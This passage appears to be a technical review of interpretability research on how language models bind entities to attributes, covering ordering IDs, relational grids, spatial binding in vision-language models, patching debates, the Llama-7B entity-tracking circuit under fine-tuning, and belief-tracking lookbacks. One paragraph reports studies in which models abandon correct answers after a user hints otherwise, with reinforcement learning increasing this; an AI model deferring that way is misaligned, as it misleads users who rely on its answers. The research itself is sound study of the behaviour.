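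The most direct test of whether the direction encodes token position inserts a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first pair and the second. If one step along the direction moved the first box to the token position that the second box used to have, it would now land on an interjection, and the model should not name the second object. But the steps worked as before, and one step still led the model to name the second object.

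The ordering direction seems to hold the order by which the model matches items, but little information about whether those items are related. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes merely appeared near each other ("the bell and Box F are scattered around"), the coordinates of an object and its neighbouring box were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than in the original texts.

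They also tried texts in which several objects share a box, so that the second object may belong in the first box. Along the direction, objects still tended to lie closer to their own box than to other boxes. This is weaker support than it appears, because early objects went in early boxes in every arrangement, so any measure that rises steadily through the list would show some of the same pattern.

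Feng and Steinhardt edited names and countries in the passage. Dai and colleagues analysed and edited the box in the query instead, and they acknowledge that their results don't explain how the model records order while reading the passage. It is reasonable to infer that both groups found the same information, but neither directly compared the binding ID vectors with the vectors Dai and colleagues studied.

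### A grid of entities and relations

A single number can't identify an attribute when a text states several facts about each entity. If the first entity is a boot made in Mexico and designed in Jordan, both countries would get the number 1. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that the model marks each attribute with two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation, which together specify a cell in a grid. Jordan would have entity index 1 and relation index 2, counting from 1.

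Their texts describe three entities under four relations, which makes twelve cells, and cover five domains: countries, cities, jobs, family and work relationships, and objects. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 1,000 template texts in each domain as short stories. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the researchers used partial least squares to predict the two indices from the layer 15 activation at each attribute word.

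Two to five components were enough for near-perfect predictions. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted on the first two components, with entities separated along one direction and relations along another. Dai and colleagues tested whether the regular layout of the stories had created the grid by writing 13 arrangements in which entities had different numbers and combinations of relations. The fit stayed at an *R*² of about 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit).

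To test whether the relation index follows the order in which relations first appear or the order of the words about each entity, they left the first entity's facts alone but shuffled or removed facts about the second and third. A projection fitted to the altered texts still predicted the indices in the originals, and vice versa, with an *R*² of about 0.8. The relation index is therefore mostly independent of word order, though the drop from 0.95 suggests that word order has some effect.

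The causal tests used an indirect question: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. The question doesn't mention living anywhere, so the model can't find the answer by matching a phrase in the story. The researchers moved each attribute's activation across 10,000 points of the two-dimensional plane and recorded that attribute's logit. The logit was highest in a region around the attribute's own cell and lower further out. In some domains a few cells had no visible region, which the researchers attribute to reducing the representation to two dimensions.

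Disturbing the activations within the subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while a similar disturbance in a random subspace had little effect. More specific edits supported the idea that the model takes the relation index from the example (Perm) and the entity index from the person in the question (Jose), then combines them at the last token to select a cell. Shifting the relation index at the example, the entity index at the name, or either index at the last token lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell.

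The grid's regularity is less certain. The regression also predicted indices renumbered as 1, 3, 9, 27 or as 1, 5, 30, 100, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the model preserves order but not exact numbers. However, they tried only increasing sequences. A regression can generally map four separate clusters in three or more dimensions onto any four numbers, including scrambled ones, so a good fit with several components is weak evidence that the model preserves order.

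The grid also encodes some meaning beyond the index. Attributes under relations with similar meanings, such as "hates being" and "dislikes being", had similar representations in the subspace.

A single projection also doesn't work for every domain. For example, one fitted to stories about jobs may predict the indices poorly in stories about cities. Adding a translation vector, the average difference between the two domains, improved the predictions, and Dai and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared structure. However, they computed a separate vector for each cell, so choosing the right one requires already knowing the indices. The translation vector alone sometimes predicted the indices better than the untranslated activation did, and they acknowledge that the vector may contain index information.

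The method has some practical promise. On short texts about people's occupations and genders, it identified the right person in 95% of cases that fit a stereotype and 94% of cases that contradicted one, compared with roughly 93% and 83% for an earlier Hessian-based method. In documents from a standard relation-extraction dataset, which were not written for the experiment, the indices were easier to recover when a document resembled those used for fitting.

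### When the objects are in a picture

Vision-language models answer questions about images, which have no word order. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* had found that these models use an object's position to bind its features, but had not identified where in the model the position information arises. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, called visual tokens, which a language model processes along with the question. Either part could compute the order of the objects.

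Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. In their simplest task, the model sees three coloured squares in a row or column and has to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They first replaced the last token's activation with one from a question about a different image and direction. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing it at layers up to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the original image that was in the same place as the other question's answer. From layer 23 on, it named the colour that was correct for the other image. As with text, the model determines a place in the order before it retrieves what is there.

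To find where the order comes from, Cui and colleagues trained probes to read left, middle or right from the visual tokens covering the squares. The probes also gave consistent readings on the empty background, in strips running through each square. They then swapped tokens between opposite sides of the image, arranging the colours so that the swap changed only the ordering information. Swapping the squares' tokens alone did not reliably change the answer, but swapping whole strips did, even when the swap came before the language model had processed the tokens. The ordering information is therefore spread over the background, whereas in text researchers have found it at one token or a few adjacent ones.

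They next removed this information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background with that of an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after, and guessing would score 0.33.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.00 → 0.62 | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.19 |
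| Gemma-3-4b | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.64 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.55 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.42 |

Most scores stayed above chance, which suggests that the language model can partly reconstruct the order. Swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer in the middle layers (11 to 20 in the main example). Cui and colleagues conclude that the order comes mainly from the vision encoder, with the language model as a backup. Pixtral is an exception, because strip swaps affected it only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers in which it built its own order after the removal. It therefore appears to get little of the order from its vision encoder, which may be why it did poorly on the task to begin with.

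The researchers also separated order from position, as Dai and colleagues had done for text. They shifted the row of squares so that the same spot in the image held the rightmost square in one layout and the leftmost in another. A probe trained on both layouts could tell these two squares apart, so the vision encoder represents order. A probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, so the encoder also represents absolute position. Swaps also showed a mix of order and position. When only the language model's own ordering information was available, the answers followed relative order almost exclusively.

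Finally, they tried to correct the models' mistakes on photographs by adding the probes' directions to every visual token. This fixed 40% of Gemma-3-4b's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These are upper bounds, because they chose the best strength for each photograph after seeing the outcome. With one strength for all photographs, the figures were 27% and 43%.

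### Can an edit create the mechanism it seems to find?

Several of these results come from editing a few directions in an activation and watching the answer change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such an edit can have this effect even if the model doesn't normally use those directions. This can happen when a direction combines a disconnected part, which varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays the same. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to a value it doesn't normally take.

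They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For input *x*, the three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Normally only the third unit affects the output, because the first is disconnected and the second is dormant, holding 0 for every input. When the input is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to transfer the input successfully, but it doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output.

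Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John handed someone a bottle of milk, and must name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name came first. This method adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

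| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output. The researchers even found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They argue that the residual stream is safer because everything the model adds at a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. They recommend searching there and checking the result by other means.

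Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well include a disconnected part. They use the copying network to show this. The direction (0, 0, 1), which isolates the working unit, has a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from 5 into 1 with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

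That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output is 5. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same remainder and also gives 5. The test therefore accepts both directions in this network. This is a problem with the test, but not the one the reply describes.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. In their own replication, the residual stream direction changed it in about 70%. They also point out that the percentage reduction can mislead, because a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by noting that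 several components often share a task, so three such shifts together could change the answer. Both groups agree that the residual stream direction represents the order of the names.

The objection applies more to some binding results than to others. It hardly applies to Cui and colleagues' strip swaps, which replace whole vectors. Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions add average differences between ordinary activations, with no prior search for an effective direction.

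The evidence for the ordering direction is somewhat more open to doubt. Dai and colleagues chose the direction by how much activations vary along it rather than by its effect on answers, so they avoided the kind of search that can settle on a dormant pathway. But they did not check which part of the direction later layers use, and multiplying the existing coordinate by four may produce values the model never produces on its own. Their edits with measured differences are better evidence because they stay closer to normal activations.

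For the grid, Dai and colleagues fitted the subspace to the indices, not the answers. Their comparison with a random subspace rules out general damage, but a direction that worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use would also pass this test. The corrections on photographs have a similar weakness, because adding a direction can repair an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

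## The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B and how fine-tuning strengthens it

Binding information can affect an answer only if one part of the model writes it and another reads it. A large transformer has a thousand or more attention heads, and most have little to do with any one task. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components that together carry out the task. They have mapped a circuit for binding in Llama-7B, the smallest of the original LLaMA models. They then looked for the circuit's attention heads in versions of the model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on new data.

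### Finding components with a trained mask

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, an early search for the components that bind variables, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-13B arithmetic problems that assign values to *x* and *y* and then ask for, say, their sum. They expected some components to copy the value of *x* to the last token, where the model would combine it with *y*, and they looked for these among 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLPs.

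There are too many combinations of components to test one by one, so Davies and colleagues specified how the model should respond to patching the right components, then trained a mask to find a set that produces this response. They call each requirement a desideratum.

The first is value dependence. Suppose the original problem sets *x* = 42 and *y* = 17 and asks for *x* + *y*, which is 59. An alternative problem changes *x* to 63, so its answer is 80. Patching the components that carry *x* from the alternative run into the original should change the answer to 80, but so would patching the components that write the finished answer.

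The second requirement, operation invariance, distinguishes the two. The alternative problem now keeps both values but asks for *x* − *y*, which is 25. Components that carry *x* hold 42 in both runs, so patching them should leave the answer at 59. Patching components that write the final answer would change it to 25.

The mask gives each component a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which mixes its original activation **v** with its activation in the alternative run:

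$$
w\,\mathbf{v} + (1-w)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{alt}}.
$$

Training lowers the weights of components that help meet the requirements, and a penalty keeps most of the others at 1, which means no patching. After training, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1. The table shows how often the patched model gave the required answer on new problems. The researchers trained the mask only on addition and subtraction, so the multiplication columns show whether the same components also work for that operation.

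| Components patched | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten, trained on value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten, trained on both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With value dependence as the only requirement, the mask selected ten MLPs, mostly in later layers. These failed the second test, as we would expect of components that write the finished answer. With both requirements, the mask selected nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP in layer 27. Their success on multiplication suggests that the model fetches a variable's value in much the same way regardless of what it then computes. The experiment used just 90 test problems, and Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer. It also does not show how these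 heads find the right variable.

### Tracing the route backwards

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tried to trace the whole path from the text to the answer, using the box task without any operations. Llama-7B reads a description of seven boxes, beginning "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The description names the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't find the same phrase and copy the next word. Llama-7B answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

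Their main method was path patching. Ordinary patching of a head affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching changes the output only as one chosen later component receives it, so it tests a single connection. The replacement activations come from a text with random boxes, objects and question. If the correct object has probability $p_{\text{orig}}$ before the patch and $p_{\text{patch}}$ after it, the connection's score is

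$$
\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{orig}}}{p_{\text{orig}}}.
$$

A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, gives −0.25. The most negative scores mark the connections that matter most.

The search starts at the output and works backwards. Prakash and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the prediction, then for heads that affect those, and so on. They found four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

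1. **Structure readers** operate at the box's label in the description, the first "F". They attend mainly to words in the same clause.
2. **Position detectors** operate at the label in the question, the second "F". They attend to the first "F" and copy information that the structure readers have left there.
3. **Position transmitters** operate at the last token, "the". They attend to the second "F" and copy the information from there.
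4. **Value fetchers** also operate at the last token, mostly in later layers. The transmitted information shapes their queries, so they attend to "apple" and copy it into the prediction.

In the last step, the value fetchers read the object from its own token. The architecture would also have let the model store a copy of the object at the first "F", which comes after "apple", and fetch it from there. A separate experiment supports the direct route. The researchers stopped the last token from attending to a chosen earlier position, then restored the connection one layer at a time. The last token had to attend to the label in the question in early layers and to the correct object in later ones. Blocking a random position made no difference.

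Prakash and colleagues kept all the MLPs in the circuit without testing which ones it needed. Their account therefore describes how information moves between tokens, but covers little of how the model transforms that information at each token.

### From 90 heads to 72

Path patching ranks the heads but does not determine how many to include in the circuit. The researchers started with 90 heads (5 structure readers, 25 position detectors, 10 position transmitters and 50 value fetchers) and then removed those that contributed little.

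Removing one head at a time could make a useful head look useless, because similar heads might compensate. To test a head *v*, they therefore first removed a set *K* of up to 30% of the other heads in its group. With *F* for accuracy and *C* for the circuit, the contribution of *v* is

$$
\frac{F(C\setminus K) - F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))}{F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))}.
$$

If the circuit scores 0.50 without *K* and 0.48 without *K* and *v*, then *v* contributes about 4%. Prakash and colleagues dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 5, 20, 7 and 40 heads in the four groups, or 72 in total. A few heads are counted more than once because a head can operate at several positions, so the circuit contains 67 different heads out of the model's 1,024.

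To test the circuit by itself, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average, which removes any information about the particular text. Accuracy stayed at 0.66, so the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's accuracy it reproduces, was 1.00. Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero.

These heads are enough for the task, but other heads in the model can also help. The table shows accuracy after removing one whole group of heads, first from the isolated circuit and then from the full model.

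| Group removed | Circuit | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Structure readers | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Position detectors | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Position transmitters | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Value fetchers | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The full model does better in every case, so some heads outside the circuit must either take part in the task or take over when the usual heads are missing. The structure readers look least essential, since the isolated circuit still scores far above chance without them.

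### What the heads pass on

The information the heads carry about Box F could be the box's label, its object, or its place in the list, and where they attend doesn't show which. Prakash and colleagues trained masks to tell these possibilities apart, with a requirement for each.

In the paper's example, the original text has a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z. The question is about Box X, so the normal answer is "document". The alternative text has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and its question depends on the hypothesis being tested.

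| If the patched heads carry | The alternative text asks about | The original run should now answer |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B | cup |
| The box's label | Box Y | pot |
| The object's position | Box C | cross |

"Cup" doesn't appear in the original text, so it could only have come from the patch. The alternative text mentions Box Y only in the question, so "pot" would mean that the heads passed on the label and the model looked it up. "Cross" is third in the original list, the same position as "computer" in the other list.

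The masks selected all 40 value fetchers for the object. For position, they selected 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters. The structure readers responded to none of the three requirements, and the researchers named them from their attention patterns alone.

Prakash and colleagues then tested what kind of positional information the transmitters carry. They varied the alternative text and measured how often patching the five selected transmitters still made the model output the object at the corresponding place.

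| Change to the alternative text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra words between the object and its box | 0.38 |
| No commas between clauses | 0.38 |
| An introductory phrase before the list | 0.35 |
| An extra clause at the end | 0.31 |
| An extra clause at the start | 0.25 |
| Extra boxes mentioned before the relevant clause | 0.20 |
| "Is not in" instead of "is in" in the relevant clause | 0.18 |
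| The box named before the object in the relevant clause | 0.16 |

Extra words did little harm, even though they shift every later token, but an extra clause at the start did more. The expected answer in that test did not take the added clause into account, so a model that counts clauses from the beginning would get it wrong. The researchers suggest that the model numbers the pairings of objects and boxes, which fits Dai and colleagues' evidence for ordering IDs. The wording of a pairing also seems to matter, judging by the last two rows.

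The best of these figures is only 0.38. One reason may be that the patch changes five heads, while others still carry the original position. Position may also be only part of what the model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the positional account predicts behaviour poorly with seven boxes. In newer models, they found that the positional signal is weak in the middle of a long list, where models also rely on the identity of the items. The circuit's faithfulness of 1.00 is consistent with this, because it shows only that the 72 heads are enough to do the task. The patching results concern whether "position" fully describes what those heads pass on.

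### The same heads after fine-tuning

The research compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations that users had shared, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on computer-generated arithmetic problems. Goat was trained with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, while FLoat's training changed the weights directly.

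Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads in Llama-7B, then tested the same heads at the same positions in each of the other models.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

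Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems raised entity-tracking accuracy by 16 percentage points, even though those problems contain no boxes. Llama-7B's original circuit still accounts for most of the accuracy of the tuned models, and in Goat the circuit alone is more accurate than the full Llama-7B model. Fine-tuning has therefore made the circuit's heads better at the task, but by themselves they account for only 7 of the 16 points gained in Goat and 6 in FLoat.

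Prakash and colleagues next searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch. Each circuit had 175 heads in the same four groups and reproduced almost all of its model's accuracy (0.99 for Goat and 1.00 for FLoat). The groups did the same jobs as in Llama-7B. They conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit without changing how it works.

The claim about added components is questionable because the searches in Goat and FLoat started from 200 heads, compared with 90 in Llama-7B. A larger circuit was therefore likely even if the models had been identical. The new circuits are also only rough supersets of the Llama-7B circuit, since each contains 54 of its 72 entries.

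Some of the "new" heads appear to have been already useful before fine-tuning. When Goat's circuit was run inside the unmodified Llama-7B, with the heads outside the circuit silenced, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the full model. This closed about two-thirds of the gap to Goat without changing any weights. FLoat's circuit gave a smaller improvement, to 0.69. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama-7B contains heads that push its output away from the correct answer. If so, fine-tuning might help partly by weakening those heads' influence, though the researchers did not test this.

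More generally, two different lists of components can describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from Pythia models for copying words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections specific to one frequency band worked nearly as well for the others. The connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of accuracy in all but the smallest model. An increase from 72 heads to 175 is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism has grown.

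### Copying activations between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one text instead of the usual one model and two texts. They run Goat on a text, save the outputs of certain heads, and insert them at the same heads while Llama-7B processes that text. If Llama-7B's accuracy rises, Goat's version of those outputs must be better.

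Inserting the outputs of Goat's value fetchers raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the tuned models, and inserting those of the position transmitters also improved it substantially. If fine-tuning had changed the directions in which the model encodes information, Llama-7B would have been unable to use Goat's activations. The results were similar with FLoat as the source.

The researchers attribute Goat's higher accuracy to both the value fetchers and the position transmitters, but the result for the position transmitters is more informative. Value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs reflect every improvement at earlier steps as well as their own, and inserting them into Llama-7B is close to inserting Goat's answer. When Goat's position transmitter outputs were inserted, Llama-7B's own value fetchers still had to use them. Accuracy rose even so, which suggests that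 fine-tuning produces clearer positional information and that the original value fetchers can already use it.

Cross-model activation patching also doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed. A head's output can improve because its own weights have changed or because it receives better input. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes cross-model activation patching from its own method, which aims to locate the source of a difference between two models.

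### Arithmetic and code training on the full box task

The improvement from arithmetic fine-tuning also depends on the form of the test. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-7B and FLoat the original box task, which includes operations that change the boxes' contents. For boxes whose contents never changed, Llama-7B was right 97.9% of the time and FLoat 89.3%. For boxes with at least one change, Llama-7B was right 4.3% of the time and FLoat 5.9%, no better than guessing.

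The scores on unchanged boxes are likely high because the description and the required answer have the same wording ("Box 0 contains the car"), so the model can copy the phrase. Prakash and colleagues had reversed the word order to prevent this. Arithmetic training seems to help a model match a box to its object when the wording differs, which is a much narrower skill than tracking changes.

Code training did help some models track changes, and the amount of code may matter. DeepSeek's code model received 2 trillion additional tokens, while Code Llama 7B, which gained little, received 500 billion. Code and mathematics training are harder to compare because one of the mathematics datasets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data.

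Kim and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Alignment tuning consistently improved models without extra code training, especially the smaller ones. Its effect on code-trained models was mixed, although the highest score, 64.9% on boxes with at least one change, came from a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with alignment tuning. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether code training strengthens the same heads that arithmetic training does.

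### The circuit in other models

Prakash and colleagues studied one base model and one task, and say that other cases are needed to show whether their finding is typical. Later research on the box task has mostly supported their finding. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B. When an operation puts a new object in a box, these models use largely different heads for the first two steps, but pass on the object's position in the same subspace.

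Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, repeated the arithmetic training with Llama 3. Accuracy on the box task rose from 0.68 to 0.77 in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 0.72 to 0.83 in the 3-billion model, and from 0.73 to 0.85 in the 8-billion model. With only the circuit active, accuracy in the same three models rose from 0.65 to 0.69, from 0.70 to 0.75, and from 0.72 to 0.81, respectively.

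Wadhwa and colleagues then tested whether training the circuit's heads alone could improve a model. They used the tuned 8-billion-parameter model as a teacher and the untuned 3-billion-parameter model as a student. They trained the student to give the teacher's answers, with an extra objective that made each of its circuit heads represent the texts similarly to a teacher head of comparable importance. This training changed only a small share of the student's heads but raised its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.82. Training the whole student on the teacher's answers gave an accuracy of 0.78. When the researchers paired student and teacher heads at random, accuracy fell to 0.63.

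This is good evidence that strengthening existing heads can produce most of the improvement. It doesn't show that arithmetic training works this way, because the student was trained on the box task itself.

Results from other model families are less uniform. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about a billion active parameters on sentences that place two people in two cities. OLMoE named the correct city 91% of the time, OLMo 79% and Pythia 49%. In OLMo and OLMoE, the most important heads attended to the previous token. In Pythia, the five heads that looked most relevant to binding gave the correct city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one, and they attended most to the start of the text. Llama-7B's circuit may therefore be a poor guide to small models that barely manage the task.

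### Does tuning reuse circuits in other tasks?

Evidence from tasks other than binding suggests that fine-tuning often, but not always, reuses existing circuits. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the recipient-naming task used by Makelov and colleagues. The average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names grew from 6.3 after one pass through the data to 26.8 after a hundred. Existing heads became stronger, and some other heads began to do the same jobs. These added heads never accounted for more than about a fifth of the circuit's performance, and for less than 2% after a hundred passes.

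In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that such studies choose tasks the model can already do. They fine-tuned three models on mathematical tasks the models initially did badly. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits.

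The objection about the choice of tasks is fair, and it applies to Llama-7B, which was already far above chance before fine-tuning. The evidence for new circuits is harder to interpret. Prakash and colleagues compared lists of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues also found little change by that measure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the connections in a circuit can differ without a corresponding difference in function.

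Training for long chains of reasoning may be a clearer exception. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that this training produces new specialised heads, which accumulate when a model learns from worked examples or from another model's outputs.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own outputs instead of showing it answers to imitate, so one might expect it to disturb circuits less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by both methods. Reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and imitation kept 52%. But each circuit contains roughly half of the model's 576 heads, so random sets of the same sizes would include about 51% of the original heads for reinforcement learning and 46% for imitation. The imitation result is only slightly above chance, and the circuit-finding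 method may be too coarse to identify what either kind of training preserved.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, used a much smaller set of heads. They studied how models choose between a statement in the prompt and a conflicting fact from memory, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with several methods. In every trained version they examined, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. None of the eight heads for a memory task were among them.

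They also found a direction in the starting model's activations that made it follow the prompt more often. Subtracting this direction from the trained models removed most of the gains from imitation and from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning had barely changed how often the model followed the prompt, so the overlap in its heads is not evidence about how it produces an improvement.

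*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides a stronger test of reinforcement learning. It examines prompts that lead a model to abandon a correct answer, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. In three models, eight heads accounted for 69–92% of these switches, and such heads already existed before any assistant training. The final stage of reinforcement learning made models more responsive to the hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

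To explain this increase, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the versions of a model from before and after that stage. Swapping the patterns in six middle layers moved each version's response to a suggested answer 61–73% of the way towards the other's. In a first set of controls, swapping the patterns in some random groups of layers had as large an effect in one of the two models, apparently because those groups included a layer with an important head from the circuit. Groups that avoided the circuit's layers had little effect.

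*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which some models skip their written reasoning when the prompt contains an empty space for it. Only five to seven heads in each model give that space much attention, and patching single heads between models indicated that reinforcement learning changes the behaviour through these same heads. Neither study involves binding, so they don't test whether reinforcement learning also strengthens the heads that match boxes to objects.

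## Lookbacks and the tracking of characters' beliefs

In Llama-7B's circuit, the last heads in the chain find an object by using information that earlier heads have brought to the final token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* gives a general account of this kind of retrieval and tests it on stories in which two characters know different things. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues call the pattern a lookback and report three of them in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct when it answers questions about what a character believes.

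### One reference in two places

A lookback starts with a reference, such as an ordering ID, at an early token. The model copies this reference to two other tokens. One copy, at the recalled token, serves as an address and sits beside a payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, at the lookback token later in the text, serves as a pointer. An attention head at the lookback token then matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward, a step called dereferencing.

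The match depends on the attention score. If **p** is the pointer, **a** is the address, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices with which a head makes its queries and keys, the score is proportional to

$$
(W_Q\,\mathbf{p})^{\top}(W_K\,\mathbf{a}).
$$

The two copies can be different vectors, as long as they match after the head's matrices transform them. Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis similarly allowed an entity and its attribute to carry different vectors for the same binding ID.

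Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest that training might produce this arrangement because a model reads the story before the question and can't work out the answer to every possible question in advance. It can instead store information under an address and construct the pointer once it has read the question.

Lookbacks resemble induction heads, which help models to continue repeated text. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later reaches "Mrs" again. At the first mention, one head copies "Mrs" to the position of "Dalloway". At the second "Mrs", an induction head matches that word to the copy and predicts "Dalloway". The model makes only one copy because the second "Mrs" can be matched to it directly. In a lookback, the model copies the reference both to the token that holds the information and to the lookback token that later retrieves it, so the lookback token can be an unrelated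 word or even a punctuation mark.

### Stories about who knows what

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and want. In a classic test, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box, and the participant has to predict where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there.

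To study such reasoning with interventions, researchers need stories that stay coherent when they change one element. Stories in BigToM, an earlier collection, often don't. In one, someone opens a gate and releases water, and the flood that follows would make no sense if the gate stayed closed. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of template stories with interchangeable names, objects and contents. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee.

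The prompt also states that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Carla therefore believes that the cup contains coffee, but the model should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

In the proposed algorithm, the model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. It then copies the character and container IDs to the token of the drink they go with, so that token holds the information for two successive lookbacks.

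| Token | Address for the binding lookback | Payload | Address for the answer lookback | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first container | first drink | first drink | "beer" |
| coffee | second character, second container | second drink | second drink | "coffee" |

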